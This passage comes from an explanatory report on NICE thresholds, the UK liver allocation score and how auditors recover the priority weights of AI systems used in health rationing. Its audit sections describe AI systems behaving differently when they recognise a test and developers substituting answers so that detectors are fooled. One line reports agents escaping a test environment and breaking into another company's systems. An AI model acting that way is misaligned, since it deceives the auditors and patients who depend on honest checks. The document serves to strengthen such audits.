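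NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) then compared 14 versions of the calculation, using 559 donors and 1,194 patient registrations from 2018–19. Much of the difference between the versions came from how they handled the year in which a patient joined the waiting list. The waiting-list model took account of that year, but new patients belonged to none of the years in the data, so the statisticians had to decide which year or group of years to assign them to.

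| Version | Deaths or removals from the list | Livers with a cancer patient ranked first | Estimated patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: existing formula | 49 | 5% | 4,086 |
| 4: newer data, earliest year | 51 | 3% | 4,131 |
| 5: newer data, latest year | 45 | 21% | 3,740 |
| 8: older data, latest group of years | 52 | 24% | 3,659 |
| 14: recommended | 48 | 15% | 3,886 |

(Removals here are of patients whose condition had deteriorated. Version 8 also ignored the year of joining for cancer patients.)

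Versions 4 and 5 used the same patients' records. Changing the reference year raised cancer patients' share of first places from 3% to 21%, while estimated deaths barely changed. Anyone monitoring only deaths on the list would have seen little sign of this large change in priorities.

Better data could not easily settle the choice, because most patients leave the list within two years and the records contain few later deaths. The working group eventually replaced the UK survival curves with simulated ones based on published research. It also judged the versions by how often they ranked cancer patients first. These patients made up 21% of the list, so the group rejected versions that ranked them first for under 10% of livers, as well as two that did so for more than 21%.

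The version it recommended tripled cancer patients' share of livers compared with the existing formula. It also produced 200 fewer patient-years, a drop of about 5%, though that figure is rough because it relies on the waiting-list model from one of the candidate versions. Some of the shift corrected a known error in the original score, which had made cancer look protective. But how close cancer patients' share of livers should come to their share of the waiting list is a judgement about fair access, and it was made through a statistical update.

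The update also affected the ages of recipients. People aged 60 or over received 38% of the actual transplants from these donors and 45% in the recommended simulation, mainly because cancer patients tend to be older. The working group noticed this and accepted it as a consequence of treating cancer patients more equally. Its paper dates from November 2021, more than two years before the Edinburgh researchers published their study of the score's effect on younger patients.

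NHS Blood and Transplant began using updated estimates on 4 October 2022, almost three years after the Liver Advisory Group agreed to review cancer patients' access. In April 2025, PSC Support and six other patient organisations were still asking whether the change had achieved its aim.

The authority for such changes is largely medical. Under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups*, each liver transplant unit and a representative for children's care have one vote each in the Liver Advisory Group. Health departments and the bodies that pay for care send non-voting members. The group must monitor whether patients across the UK have equal access to transplants, so looking at cancer patients' share was part of its job.

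American lung allocation went through a similar update more publicly. *Updated Cohort for Calculation of the Lung Allocation Score (LAS)* (Miller, 2020) proposed new numbers based on patients from 2015 to 2018, replacing ones based on data that ended in 2008. Anyone could comment for eight weeks. In the old formula, diabetes raised a patient's estimated rate of death on the waiting list by about 60%. In the new data, the effect was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero, so the committee proposed dropping diabetes from the formula. It planned to keep one type of pulmonary fibrosis whose effect had also reversed, because the new direction matched doctors' experience. Clinical judgement shaped this update too, but outsiders could see each number before it took effect.

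### A factor set to zero

On 23 May 2023, less than eight months after the liver update, NHS Blood and Transplant set the weight for being in hospital to zero in the models for patients without cancer. The monitoring committee and the core members of the Liver Advisory Group had discussed the change first, so it had the authority that the September 2019 change lacked. However, the published review gives no reason for it.

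In the 2018–19 data, 12% of inpatients died or became too ill for a transplant, compared with 4% of outpatients, though blood results may account for much of that gap. Being in hospital was also a statistically significant factor, whereas the American lung committee mostly removed factors that were not. Removing a useful predictor can make forecasts slightly worse, so a routine accuracy check might have flagged the removal as a fault.

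There are reasonable arguments for removing inpatients' lead in the score. Doctors decide whom to admit, and some hospitals admit people more readily than others, so a score that rewards admission could favour some centres' patients or encourage unnecessary stays. It is unclear whether the committee had this in mind. An outside observer would have seen inpatients lose their lead over otherwise identical outpatients from one day to the next. Without the committee's reasons, the observer could not have known whether the change was a deliberate correction or a mistake.

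### How NICE handled its own change

The public rule can also change, as it did in 2026 when ministers raised NICE's threshold range from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY while appraisals were under way. NICE usually applies a new method only to evaluations that start after the manual changes. NICE's *Rationale for implementation approach* explains why it made an exception. A higher threshold can raise the price a company gets, so companies might have delayed or abandoned their appraisals to wait for it, creating a backlog.

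NICE therefore set rules for medicines that had their last committee meeting before the change but did not yet have published final draft guidance. If a medicine was cost-effective under the old range, NICE went ahead as usual. If it was not, but the company indicated that the new range could reverse the result, NICE paused the guidance until ministers gave their direction. It would then add £5,000 to the highest ICER that the committee had been willing to accept, without further discussion. If a medicine would still fail under the new range, NICE rejected it without waiting for the direction.

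The invented treatment costs £28,000 per QALY. A committee that had set its limit at £25,000 would have refused it, but the adjustment raises the limit to £30,000, so the treatment passes. If uncertainty about the evidence had led the committee to stop at £22,000, the new limit would be £27,000 and the treatment would still fail. The adjustment preserves the committee's reasons for being more or less generous, though the percentage increase varies, from 25% for a limit of £20,000 to 17% for one of £30,000.

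The change is larger for severe illness. With a severity weight of 1.7, the bottom of the range rises from £34,000 to £42,500 per actual QALY, an increase of £8,500. The relative priority for severely ill patients stays the same, so an auditor who tested only the severity weight would find no drift.

NICE also planned to restart the paused appraisals under the old range if no direction came in good time. Software suppliers could usefully copy this arrangement, which specified the old rule, the new one, the event that would trigger the switch and how to handle cases caught in between.

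### Should a clinical cut-off follow the threshold?

The arithmetic for updating a clinical tool is easy. For the £600 treatment, the cut-off at each threshold is:

at λ = £20,000: (600 ÷ 20,000 + 0.01) ÷ 0.21 = 0.19

at λ = £25,000: (600 ÷ 25,000 + 0.01) ÷ 0.21 = 0.16

A tool that keeps its cut-off at 0.19 still applies a threshold of £20,000 per QALY, below the new lower limit of £25,000. Suppose 100 patients each have a 17.5% chance of the disease. They would all be treated under the new cut-off but not under the old one. Treatment would gain them about 2.7 QALYs in total and cost £60,000. Spent elsewhere, that money would buy 3 QALYs at £20,000 each or 2.4 at £25,000, so treating them is slightly harmful overall at the old figure and slightly beneficial at the new one. At the £15,000 per QALY that the government uses in its own impact assessments, other patients would lose 4 QALYs.

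The argument for updating the tool is consistency. NICE proposed using the higher range across all its guidance. Its *Consultation comments and responses* reports support for a similar transition in clinical guidelines and devices if the government brought them into scope. In the government's consultation, 89% of business respondents wanted the ministerial power to cover all guidance on health spending. But 53% of all respondents opposed this, and the Department of Health and Social Care limited the power to technology appraisals and evaluations of treatments for ultra-rare diseases.

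NICE applies the new range only to technology appraisals, so most clinical tools should not adopt it automatically. If a cut-off comes from a NICE guideline, the supplier should keep it until NICE changes the guideline. If NICE has recommended a medicine through a technology appraisal, the tool should follow that recommendation. A hospital that chose £20,000 for its own purposes can move to £25,000, but it should make that decision openly, after considering what the extra treatment will displace, rather than accept an automatic update to match NICE.

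Updating λ alone could also make the tool reflect NICE's methods less accurately. The utilities that NICE adopted in August 2026 generally reduce the QALYs gained by relieving symptoms. If they lower the benefit of this treatment from 0.2 to 0.17 QALYs and leave the harm unchanged, the cut-off at £25,000 is 0.034 ÷ 0.18, or 0.19, the same as the original cut-off.

### Language models that change under the same name

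A hospital can look up when NICE changed its manual, but it may not notice when a supplier changes a language model. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, both now retired. The June version was less willing to answer opinion surveys and sensitive questions. In the first release of their study, that version also appeared to have lost the ability to recognise prime numbers, with accuracy falling from 98% to 2%.

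Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found a simpler explanation. Every number in that test was prime. When they tried numbers that were not prime, the March version usually called them prime and the June version usually called them composite. Neither version could do the task well, and the default answer was mainly what had changed. A triage test made up entirely of emergencies would mislead a hospital in the same way, because a model that started sending fewer people to hospital would seem to have lost medical knowledge. Including patients who aren't emergencies helps show whether the model's judgement or its cut-off has changed.

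*Value Drifts* (2025), by Mehar Bhatia, Shravan Nayak and colleagues, repeatedly tested versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 during training, using questions on which people's values differ. Most of the models' positions formed during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. The next stage, when it learns which of two answers people prefer, usually changed them little. But when the researchers built preference data in which the two answers deliberately differed in values, the positions did move, by amounts that depended on the training method. A supplier's choice of training method could therefore alter a model's priorities even if the data stayed the same.

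Training for one purpose can also change behaviour elsewhere. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, after extra training on code with hidden security flaws, sometimes gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This is an extreme case, and ordinary updates need not have similar effects, but it shows that a developer can't infer from the subject of the training data which priorities will stay the same.

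There is little evidence from health care. The earlier studies of kidney allocation and blood glucose control show that extra training or a newer model can change the answers, but neither measures a rationing weight across successive releases. No published study appears to have given several versions of a language model the same patients, with stated QALY gains, and compared the implied thresholds or severity weights. No one seems to have tested how long models keep using the old range of £20,000 to £30,000 after it changed. That range was in use for two decades, so it probably appears in their training text far more often than the new one.

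### Inferring how doctors' priorities changed

Doctors' own priorities move too, which matters for any system that learns from their decisions. Alihan Hüyük, Daniel Jarrett and Mihaela van der Schaar developed a way to trace such changes in *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (2022), and applied it to liver transplants. A contextual bandit is a standard model of someone who repeatedly chooses between options, sees some of the results and learns from them. The researchers worked backwards, using a record of choices to estimate what the decision-maker believed at each point. In simplified form:

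chance of choosing patient i at time t ∝ exp(α × (ρₜ · xᵢ))

Here xᵢ lists the facts about the patient and the organ on offer, ρₜ gives the weight on each fact at time t, and α sets how consistently the decision-maker picks the option that looks best. The usual approach assumes ρ never changes and estimates a single set of weights for the whole period.

Suppose two patients differ only by one unit on a blood test. In the first year doctors choose the sicker one 60% of the time, and five years later 75% of the time. The log-odds rise from 0.41 to 1.10, so the weight on the blood test appears to have grown 2.7 times. But the same change would appear if doctors had only become more consistent, which would raise α. An analyst can distinguish the two explanations by checking the apparent weights on other factors, because greater consistency would increase them all in the same proportion.

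Hüyük and colleagues assume that doctors keep the same aim and change their beliefs about which transplants will achieve it. If doctors start to give younger patients priority, the method attributes this to a new belief about how much those patients benefit, although the doctors may instead have decided that younger patients' years should count for more. The doctors' choices alone don't show which change occurred. The researchers couldn't check the estimates against real transplant records either, because nobody knows the doctors' true weights, so they had to test accuracy on simulated decisions.

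A system trained on 20 years of such decisions without accounting for their dates would learn a mix of old and new priorities that perhaps no doctor held in any one year. It could match the historical record well and still be out of date on the day a hospital installed it.

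## How an audit recovers a system's priorities

An AI system's priorities are easier to recover than a doctor's because an auditor can make the software repeat a decision with one patient's age changed, as often as the budget allows. Nobody can ask the doctors who allocated livers in 2005 to do this. Auditors have four main methods.

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
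| Indifference search | Invented cases with stated QALY gains | The exchange rate between two groups | Answers that switch back and forth |
| Choice experiment | Hundreds of varied cases and a logit model | Several weights at once, with confidence intervals | Answers that are almost random, or perfectly consistent |
| One-attribute test | Real records and a way to rerun them | The effect of one detail on a score or choice | Edited records that describe impossible patients |
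| Inference from logs | Past decisions, including who was passed over | The weights that best explain those decisions | Trade-offs that never came up |

### Searching for the point of indifference

Suppose a hospital has openly adopted NICE's severity weights for one of its queues and wants to know whether its language model applies the weight of 1.2. The auditor invents two groups of ten patients, all the same age, who could each expect 16 QALYs if healthy. The moderately ill patients can each expect 8 QALYs with their illness, so they get no extra weight. The severely ill patients can each expect 2, a shortfall of 14 QALYs or 87.5%, which earns a weight of 1.2 on both of NICE's measures. The hospital can treat only one group, and treatment costs the same for either. Treating them would add a total of 10 QALYs for the moderately ill group or x QALYs for the severely ill group.

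If the system gives each QALY for the severely ill a weight of w, it is indifferent when w × x = 10, so w = 10 ÷ x. The auditor finds that point by repeatedly narrowing the range:

| x | Group the system chooses |
|---|---|
| 10 | Severely ill |
| 4 | Moderately ill |
| 7 | Severely ill |
| 5.5 | Severely ill |
| 4.75 | Moderately ill |
| 5.1 | Severely ill |

The switch comes between x = 4.75 and x = 5.1, at about 5, which implies a weight of 2.0. The rule's weight of 1.2 would put it at about 8.3. When x is between about 5 and 8.3, the system treats the severely ill even though the rule favours the moderately ill. At x = 6, for example, the severely ill group's gain counts as 7.2 QALYs under the rule, and the moderately ill group's gain counts as 10.

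A system that is indifferent between 5 QALYs for severely ill patients and 10 for moderately ill patients could be doubling the severely ill patients' QALYs or adding a flat bonus of 5. An auditor can tell which by repeating the search with 20 QALYs for the moderately ill. The new point of indifference will be 10 QALYs for the severely ill if the system doubles, and 15 if it adds a flat bonus.

Real systems also give inconsistent answers near the point where their choice switches. The auditor should ask each question several times, in both orders, and look for the gain at which the system chooses each group half the time. Narrowing the range assumes that the answer changes only once, so it is safer to test a fixed series of rates as well. *Valuing Time in Silicon* (2025) did this for travel. It offered GPT-4o routes at five average prices, from $9.70 to $48.50 per hour saved, and collected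 60 responses for each combination of conditions. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) compared a series of graded options with a fixed alternative, both with and without step-by-step reasoning. An auditor should also test with and without this reasoning, unless the hospital has fixed that setting.

With several factors, each answer rules out some combinations of weights, and a program can pick the next question to rule out as many of the remaining combinations as possible. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* used this kind of search and needed roughly 40 questions per person. The method assumes people add up weighted factors. The paper proves that, without some restriction of this kind, the information needed to find the best outcome can grow exponentially with the number of factors.

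The same paper objects to asking whether patient A or patient B should come first. It argues that such questions confuse the means of allocation with its ends, and that people should compare results for the whole system, such as deaths on the waiting list. The objection is good when a scheme's stated aim is such a result, and an auditor of organ allocation should simulate those results too. It has less force here because NICE states its severity rule as a weight on patients' QALYs, and the search measures that weight.

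### The same audit with a logit model

A choice experiment varies several features at once and separates their effects statistically. VALUEPRISM used a logit model to compare four ethical principles. With QALYs in the model, the result is a rate that an auditor can check against NICE's. For groups A and B:

log-odds of choosing A = β_Q × (Q_A − Q_B) + β_S × (S_A × Q_A − S_B × Q_B)

Q is a group's QALY gain, and S is 1 if the group is severely ill and 0 if it isn't. An extra QALY adds β_Q to the log-odds for a moderately ill group and β_Q + β_S for a severely ill one. The severity weight is the second figure divided by the first:

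weight = 1 + β_S ÷ β_Q

The auditor needs the ratio because a system that answers more erratically has smaller coefficients all round, even if its priorities are the same.

Suppose an audit of several hundred varied pairs gives β_Q = 0.40 and β_S = 0.40. The weight is then 2.0, as in the search. At x = 8.3, where the public rule favors neither option, this system would choose the severely ill patients about 93% of the time.

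The estimate also needs a confidence interval. If the standard errors are 0.03 for β_Q and 0.05 for β_S, and the two errors are unrelated, a standard approximation called the delta method gives:

standard error of the weight = √(0.05² + (β_S ÷ β_Q)² × 0.03²) ÷ 0.40 = 0.15

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 1.7 to 2.3. (If the errors are related, the formula needs another term.)

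The auditor should fix a tolerance before asking any questions, say 0.1 either side of 1.2. A wider tolerance would overlap with the same margin around 1, the weight for NICE's next band down. The system passes if the whole interval lies between 1.1 and 1.3, and fails if the whole interval lies outside that range, as it does here. If the interval crosses a boundary, the auditor asks more questions. If an interval only had to contain 1.2, a careless auditor could pass almost any system, since even an interval from 0.6 to 1.9 would qualify. Passing under the stricter rule requires a standard error of about 0.05 or less, and so several times as many cases as in this example.

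*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) used the same kind of ratio to measure how 12 models traded investment returns against risk. Each model saw each pair of investments in both orders, to remove any preference for the one listed first. Suppose an audit does the same with patient groups, and the log-odds of choosing the first group listed are 1.4 when the severely ill come first and 0.6 when the moderately ill do. Half the difference, 0.4, is the preference for the severely ill, and the average, 1.0, is the advantage of being listed first.

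The results are mostly encouraging for auditors. Every model preferred an investment with a higher return and lower risk, and the models' preferences among three options were rarely contradictory. But adding a third investment that was plainly worse than both others changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two. Such shifts can change a choice when the options are close, and a severity audit relies mostly on close choices. An auditor should therefore present the model with as many patients at a time as the hospital does.

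Buchanan and Foster read the scores behind each answer directly when a model is one that anyone can download. Those scores are the same every time, so any scatter around the fitted line means the formula is imperfect. Asking the same question 100 times adds no new information, so the auditor needs 100 different cases.

Logit models can also produce estimates that can't be interpreted. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had language models make 240 choices between hotel rooms and calculated the implied price of each feature. The larger models gave interpretable prices, but several smaller ones kept choosing the first room regardless of its features, or appeared to prefer paying more. The equivalent warning sign in a severity audit is a negative β_Q, which would mean the system prefers fewer QALYs. If β_Q is close to zero, the ratio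 is meaningless.

Perfect consistency causes the opposite problem. When Reusens and colleagues described the traveller as a student on a tight budget, Gemini 3.1 Pro took the cheaper room every time. The logit model then had no solution, because larger coefficients always fitted better. A system that applied NICE's weight flawlessly would also leave the model without a solution. The auditor should go back to the indifference search in that case, because it works best on consistent systems.

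### Changing one detail on a real record

In a one-attribute test, the auditor runs real patients' records through the system, changes one detail in each, and runs them again. A reviewer could have caught the cancer error in the first version of the UK's liver score this way.

The test shows whether a detail matters and in which direction. To find its weight, the auditor measures how much expected gain offsets it. If marking a patient as a carer moves her ahead of someone with the same expected gain, the auditor raises the other patient's gain until the order reverses. If it reverses when his gain reaches 1.3 times hers, being a carer has an implied weight of 1.3.

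*Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) uses invented patients to run a similar test on language models. The model first gives each of two patients a probability of getting treatment. The prompt then adds that one is a primary caregiver and the other has no dependants, and the model gives new probabilities. Comparing the two sets can reveal a shift too small to change which patient the model chooses. But a model's stated probabilities often don't match its choices, so the auditor should also ask it simply to choose a patient in some of the cases.

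Some edits produce unrealistic patients. Changing a man's age from 80 to 30 leaves him with dementia and two replaced hips, and the system's response to that record is poor evidence of how it treats real 30-year-olds. Other edits change too little. If the auditor alters a patient's ethnicity, the postcode may still suggest the original one. Auditors usually deal with both problems by running a second version that changes the linked details together. If the system responds differently to the two versions, the auditor knows that the linked details matter but not yet which one.

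### Working backwards from past decisions

Sometimes the auditor has only a record of the system's decisions. The auditor can then use inverse optimisation, which the survey *Inverse Optimization* (2021) explains, to look for the aims that would make those decisions the best available. If a system chose 6 QALYs for a severely ill group over 10 for a moderately ill one, its severity weight is at least 10 ÷ 6, or 1.67. If it also chose 10 QALYs for the moderately ill over 4 for the severely ill, the weight is at most 2.5. The weight therefore lies between 1.67 and 2.5, which rules out 1.2, provided the system is consistent and nothing else differed between the groups. When decisions contradict each other, the auditor looks for the weights that come closest to explaining them all.

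Inverse reinforcement learning recovers a system's priorities from a series of decisions that affect one another, such as treatment decisions for a patient over several days in intensive care.

Doubling every weight leaves every decision unchanged, so the analyst has to fix the scale, and the way they fix it can distort the result. *Trade-off preservation in inverse multi-objective convex optimization* (2017) inferred the balance of aims behind 24 past cancer treatment plans. One established method gave most of the weight to whichever aim the analyst had used to fix the scale. Refitting with a different aim fixing the scale reveals this distortion.

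The assumed formula matters even more. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) studied the allocation of 3,942 livers in the United States in 2019. It treats each recipient as preferred to the other patients who could have had that liver, which gives about 2.45 million comparisons. It describes patients by their need, meaning how soon they would die without a transplant, and their benefit, meaning how many days the liver would add to their lives. Both are estimates calculated with the method behind the UK's liver score.

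They first fitted a single weighted sum:

score = 0.0086 × benefit + 0.0137 × need

In this formula, a day of need is worth about 1.6 days of benefit, whatever the size of the difference. A model fitted afterwards compares patients mainly on need and uses benefit only when their needs are similar. In that model, no amount of benefit can make up for a difference in need of more than 65 days.

The two models can rank patients differently. Suppose one patient is ahead by 100 days on need and another by 200 days on benefit. The weighted sum ranks the second patient first (1.72 against 1.37), while the other model ranks the first patient first. An auditor who fitted only the weighted sum would report an exchange rate of 1.6 and miss the point where the trade-off stops.

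Hüyük and colleagues find that the second model better fits American practice, where patients are offered livers according to how sick they are, and doctors may then decline one to wait for another that would help their patient more. But both models include only need and benefit, so if distance or blood group decided a match, either model can attribute that effect only to chance, need or benefit.

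These methods can be partly checked against known historical changes. *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, the study of doctors' changing priorities, found that INR, a blood-clotting measure, went from the least important of eight factors in 2000 to a significant one by 2010. A severity score that relies heavily on INR had come into use in 2002, and the researchers had not given the method this information.

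Logs also contain mistakes. In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) estimated priorities from intensive-care records, removed decisions that departed sharply from what other clinicians did, and estimated the priorities again. The benefit of removing these decisions varied by disease, and the effect differed between some demographic groups. Removing unusual decisions is risky in an audit because they may be the ones that harmed a particular group. An auditor should report the weights estimated with and without those decisions.

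Staff may overrule the software, so the log has to record what the software recommended as well as the final decision. If a hospital never faced a choice with x between 5 and 8.3, the auditor cannot tell from its log whether the weight is 1.2 or 2.0, and has to supply cases in that range.

### Valuing a group more or expecting it to gain more

The hardest problem in any of these audits is that a choice reveals only the weight multiplied by the expected gain. Suppose an auditor knows from trials that a treatment adds 5 QALYs for severely ill patients and 10 for moderately ill ones, and the software ranks the two groups equally. If its forecast for the moderately ill is right, several explanations fit:

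| Software's forecast for the severely ill | Weight that explains the tie |
|---|---|
| 5 QALYs | 2.0 |
| 8.3 QALYs | 1.2 |
| 10 QALYs | 1.0 |

The software in the middle row follows the public rule perfectly but has a bad forecast. Lowering its severity weight would add a second fault without fixing the forecast. Observing more decisions of the same kind wouldn't help tell the rows apart, because the choices would be the same in every row.

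The auditor therefore has to set the gains or measure them separately. The worked audit set them by stating them in the question. For scoring software, the auditor can check the forecast against outcomes, or against trial results if treatment decisions have distorted the records.

A language model may discount the health gains stated in a prompt. For example, if the prompt says a treatment adds 5 QALYs for people with advanced pancreatic cancer, the model may use a lower figure because few of them live that long. Auditors can check for this by asking the model in a separate conversation for its own estimate of each group's gain, or by replacing the disease names with neutral labels. If the labels move the implied weight from 2.0 to 1.3, the disease names were affecting the choice, through either assumptions about prognosis or attitudes towards the people who get those diseases.

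Asking for the forecast separately has the best evidence, which comes from the triage study *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. This method doesn't require access to a model's internals. The researchers compared each model's decisions with that model's own forecasts, so they didn't need to know the right answer in each case.

The approach assumes that a system acts on the forecast it reports, which ChatGPT Health may not have done. The researchers estimated probabilities with the model it reportedly used. Decisions based on those probabilities should have caught more emergencies than the service did at the same rate of false alarms, and no single cut-off explains that gap. The researchers couldn't reproduce the service exactly, because OpenAI had not disclosed the service's instructions and safeguards.

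Stating the facts can also change what the auditor is trying to measure, as it did in the diagnosis tasks described earlier. An auditor who supplies QALY gains should therefore present them as the hospital does, or treat the result as valid only for cases where the gains are stated.

### Wording and context

In the hotel study, Llama 3.3 70B valued access to the hotel's club at HK$1,874 a night when the description mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When Reusens and colleagues cut those details, the value fell to HK$864. A severity audit could inflate the weight on severity in the same way if it described severely ill patients' symptoms in a paragraph and moderately ill patients' symptoms in a single line.

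Descriptions should therefore be equally long and detailed, and the auditor should repeat the audit in many equivalent wordings. The diabetes experiment, in which one rewording made a model respond in the wrong direction, is good evidence that this is necessary. The auditor should not simply average the results. If five wordings give weights of 0.8, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.6, the average is 1.2, but only one of the five weights is within the tolerance. If a system is that sensitive, the hospital should use one fixed wording and have the auditor test it.

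Earlier questions can also influence later ones. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues showed GPT-4 a set of cancer treatment choices from each of 50 synthetic patients, and it predicted about 70% of their other choices. A model that can pick up someone's priorities from examples may also pick up priorities from earlier audit questions. Reusens and colleagues found that three examples of a traveller choosing the more expensive room multiplied the value placed on club access by 6 to 10. The simplest remedy is to start a new conversation for every question, as Buchanan and Foster did. But if the hospital's system shows the model past decisions, the audit has to include them.

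### Forced choices and refusals

Most of these audits force the system to choose, so its answer can look like a preference where there is none. When Mahajan and colleagues let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" in abstract comparisons of values, between 48% and 100% of each model's answers were neutral.

Other results suggest this matters less. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added a neutral option to tests of social bias. Models used it, but their remaining answers rarely shifted by more than five percentage points. *GYROval* (2026) reviews a dispute over whether forced choices make a model's values look stronger or weaker than they are, so an auditor can't just apply a standard correction.

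The best remedy is to run the audit both with and without a neutral option and examine where the neutral answers fall. In the severity audit, a system that answers "equal" because it finds the options closely matched should do so mostly when x is near 5. If it gives that answer just as often at x = 2 and x = 12, it is declining to choose between patients, and the weight from its forced answers describes choices it would not make in normal use. The auditor should report the rate of neutral answers next to the weight. Discarding those answers would hide the refusals and lose evidence about where the tie lies.

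### Invented cases and recognised tests

Audit results may not carry over to real patients, because the patients in an audit come with tidy QALY gains and real ones come with a referral letter. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found a similar problem in a different kind of audit. They trained detectors to spot language models' lies and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. Training them on more examples of the original kind often made this worse.

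An auditor can check for the same problem by estimating the weight twice, once from invented cases and once from real records with independently estimated gains. The hospital can safely collect the software's results on real records by running it alongside the usual process without acting on them. If the invented cases give a weight of 1.2 and the real records give 2.0, the auditor should first check whether bad forecasts explain the gap. If they don't, 2.0 is the weight that affects patients.

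A system may also behave well only because it recognises a test. Ten patients with exactly 16 QALYs each don't look like a hospital's usual work, and a supplier who knows an audit is coming could route the questions to a better-behaved version. Goyal and colleagues simulated a related kind of cheating, in which a developer reports a system's answer to a different question from the one the auditor asked. With only the final yes-or-no answers, their detectors did no better than guessing, however many questions they asked, because a substituted answer can look just like an honest one. Detection improved with access to the score behind each answer and to the system's internal activity. The systems were 1,500 small classifiers, so the figures may not apply to language models, but the same problem probably does.

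The practical remedy for both problems is to write test cases in the format of real referrals, mix them with real ones without warning, and compare the results with those of the announced audit. No published trial of this method seems to exist for medical rationing, so the case for it rests mainly on logic. The method also needs safeguards to keep invented patients out of real queues.

### Questions only, decision logs or full access

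How many of these checks an auditor can make depends on the access the hospital and the supplier allow. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers often have only a system's answers to work with, while the developer's own staff may see everything. Access between these two levels is usually called "grey-box", but the term is ambiguous. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) it means access to the logs, instructions and settings held by an organisation that uses someone else's model. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) it means a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning or the probabilities behind its answers. A contract that promises "grey-box access" should specify which kind.

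| Access | What an outside auditor can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | Implied weights in invented cases, and the effects of order, wording and single details | Whether the hospital uses the same version and instructions, and how the system treats real patients |
| Questions and decision logs | Implied weights in real use, changes over time, and how often staff overrule the system | Whether a bad forecast or a wrong weight caused a choice, unless the log includes forecasts or outcomes |
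| Full access | The forecasts and weights inside scoring software, and signs of substituted answers | Any direct reading of a language model's implied weights |

Asking a system more questions can help an auditor more than deeper access to it. Goyal and colleagues also had detectors estimate the gap between a system's average predictions for two groups. With a reasonably large detector, raising the number of questions from 4 to 100 cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the system's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Like that gap, a severity weight is a property of a system's outputs, so an auditor who can ask thousands of questions may need little else to estimate it. Deeper access helps most in checking that the answers are genuine.

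For scoring software, full access can also settle the identification problem. An auditor of the UK's liver score can read its two survival predictions separately and see how much of a patient's rank comes from each. An auditor with a full copy of a language model still has to ask it questions.

Outside auditors of the leading AI companies usually get much less, and the developer decides what they get. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers did the only external investigation, according to Goyal and colleagues. They had six days and seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. A hospital can more easily help its own auditor, because it can keep its own record of the instructions, recommendations and overrides and hand it over without revealing the supplier's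 code.

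## Building the public rule into the system

Auditors need so many questions because they have to infer an AI system's weights from its behaviour. A hospital can avoid much of that work by keeping the weights out of the AI. The AI predicts patients' outcomes and the cost of their care, and a separate calculation, short enough for a manager to read, applies the published threshold and weights. Staff can then check the predictions against what happens and the calculation against the published rule.

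### One patient, from prediction to recommendation

Suppose a hospital runs a home rehabilitation service for people with severe lung disease, and NICE has made no recommendation about it. The hospital has publicly adopted a threshold of £25,000 per QALY and NICE's severity weights for deciding who gets a place. A doctor refers Farid, and the system gathers these figures:

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
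|---|---|---|
| QALYs with usual care | 2.3 | AI prediction |
| QALYs with the service | 2.7 | AI prediction |
| Extra cost | £11,000 | AI prediction |
| QALYs expected without the disease | 16 | National averages for his age and sex |
| Threshold (λ) | £25,000 per QALY | The hospital's published rule |
| Severity weight | 1, 1.2 or 1.7 | NICE's table |
| Equity weight | 1 | Nobody has published another figure |

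The hospital's rule also names the discount rate (3.5%) and the set of utilities. The calculator starts with severity:

absolute shortfall = 16 − 2.3 = 13.7 QALYs

proportional shortfall = 13.7 ÷ 16 = 0.86

Both measures give a weight of 1.2. The calculator then works out the weighted net health benefit:

(QALYs gained × severity weight × equity weight) − (extra cost ÷ λ)

= (0.4 × 1.2 × 1) − (11,000 ÷ 25,000) = 0.48 − 0.44 = 0.04 QALYs

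The result is positive, so the system recommends a place for Farid. It should also show that the result without the severity weight is −0.04, so the doctor can see that the recommendation depends on giving priority to severe illness. It would also be useful to show the break-even gain, 0.37 QALYs, because the recommendation reverses if Farid's actual gain is 8% or 9% less than the AI predicts.

To write the rule as a formula, the hospital has to answer questions whose answers would be hidden if a language model applied the rule. Suppose an authorised body published an equity weight of 1.25 for people in poor areas. Someone would have to decide whether a severely ill patient from a poor area gets the product of the two weights, 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5, or the sum of their increments, 1 + 0.2 + 0.25 = 1.45. They would also have to decide whether to weight the care that other poor patients lose, as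 distributional cost-effectiveness analysis does. Because this calculator works patient by patient, it is also open to the disability objection to QALYs. The hospital could respond by counting each added year of life equally for everyone, and the change would be visible in the formula.

Economists already separate the two steps. *Cost-Effectiveness of Metoclopramide, Paracetamol, and Ceftriaxone for the Prevention of Infections* estimates the costs and QALYs of eight strategies for treating stroke patients, then applies each of the three Dutch thresholds, from €20,000 to €80,000 per QALY. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* applies a threshold of £20,000 per QALY to AI breast screening, citing NICE's 2025 guidance. Anyone who prefers a different threshold can keep the predicted costs and QALYs and redo only the valuation.

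### A language model that uses the calculator

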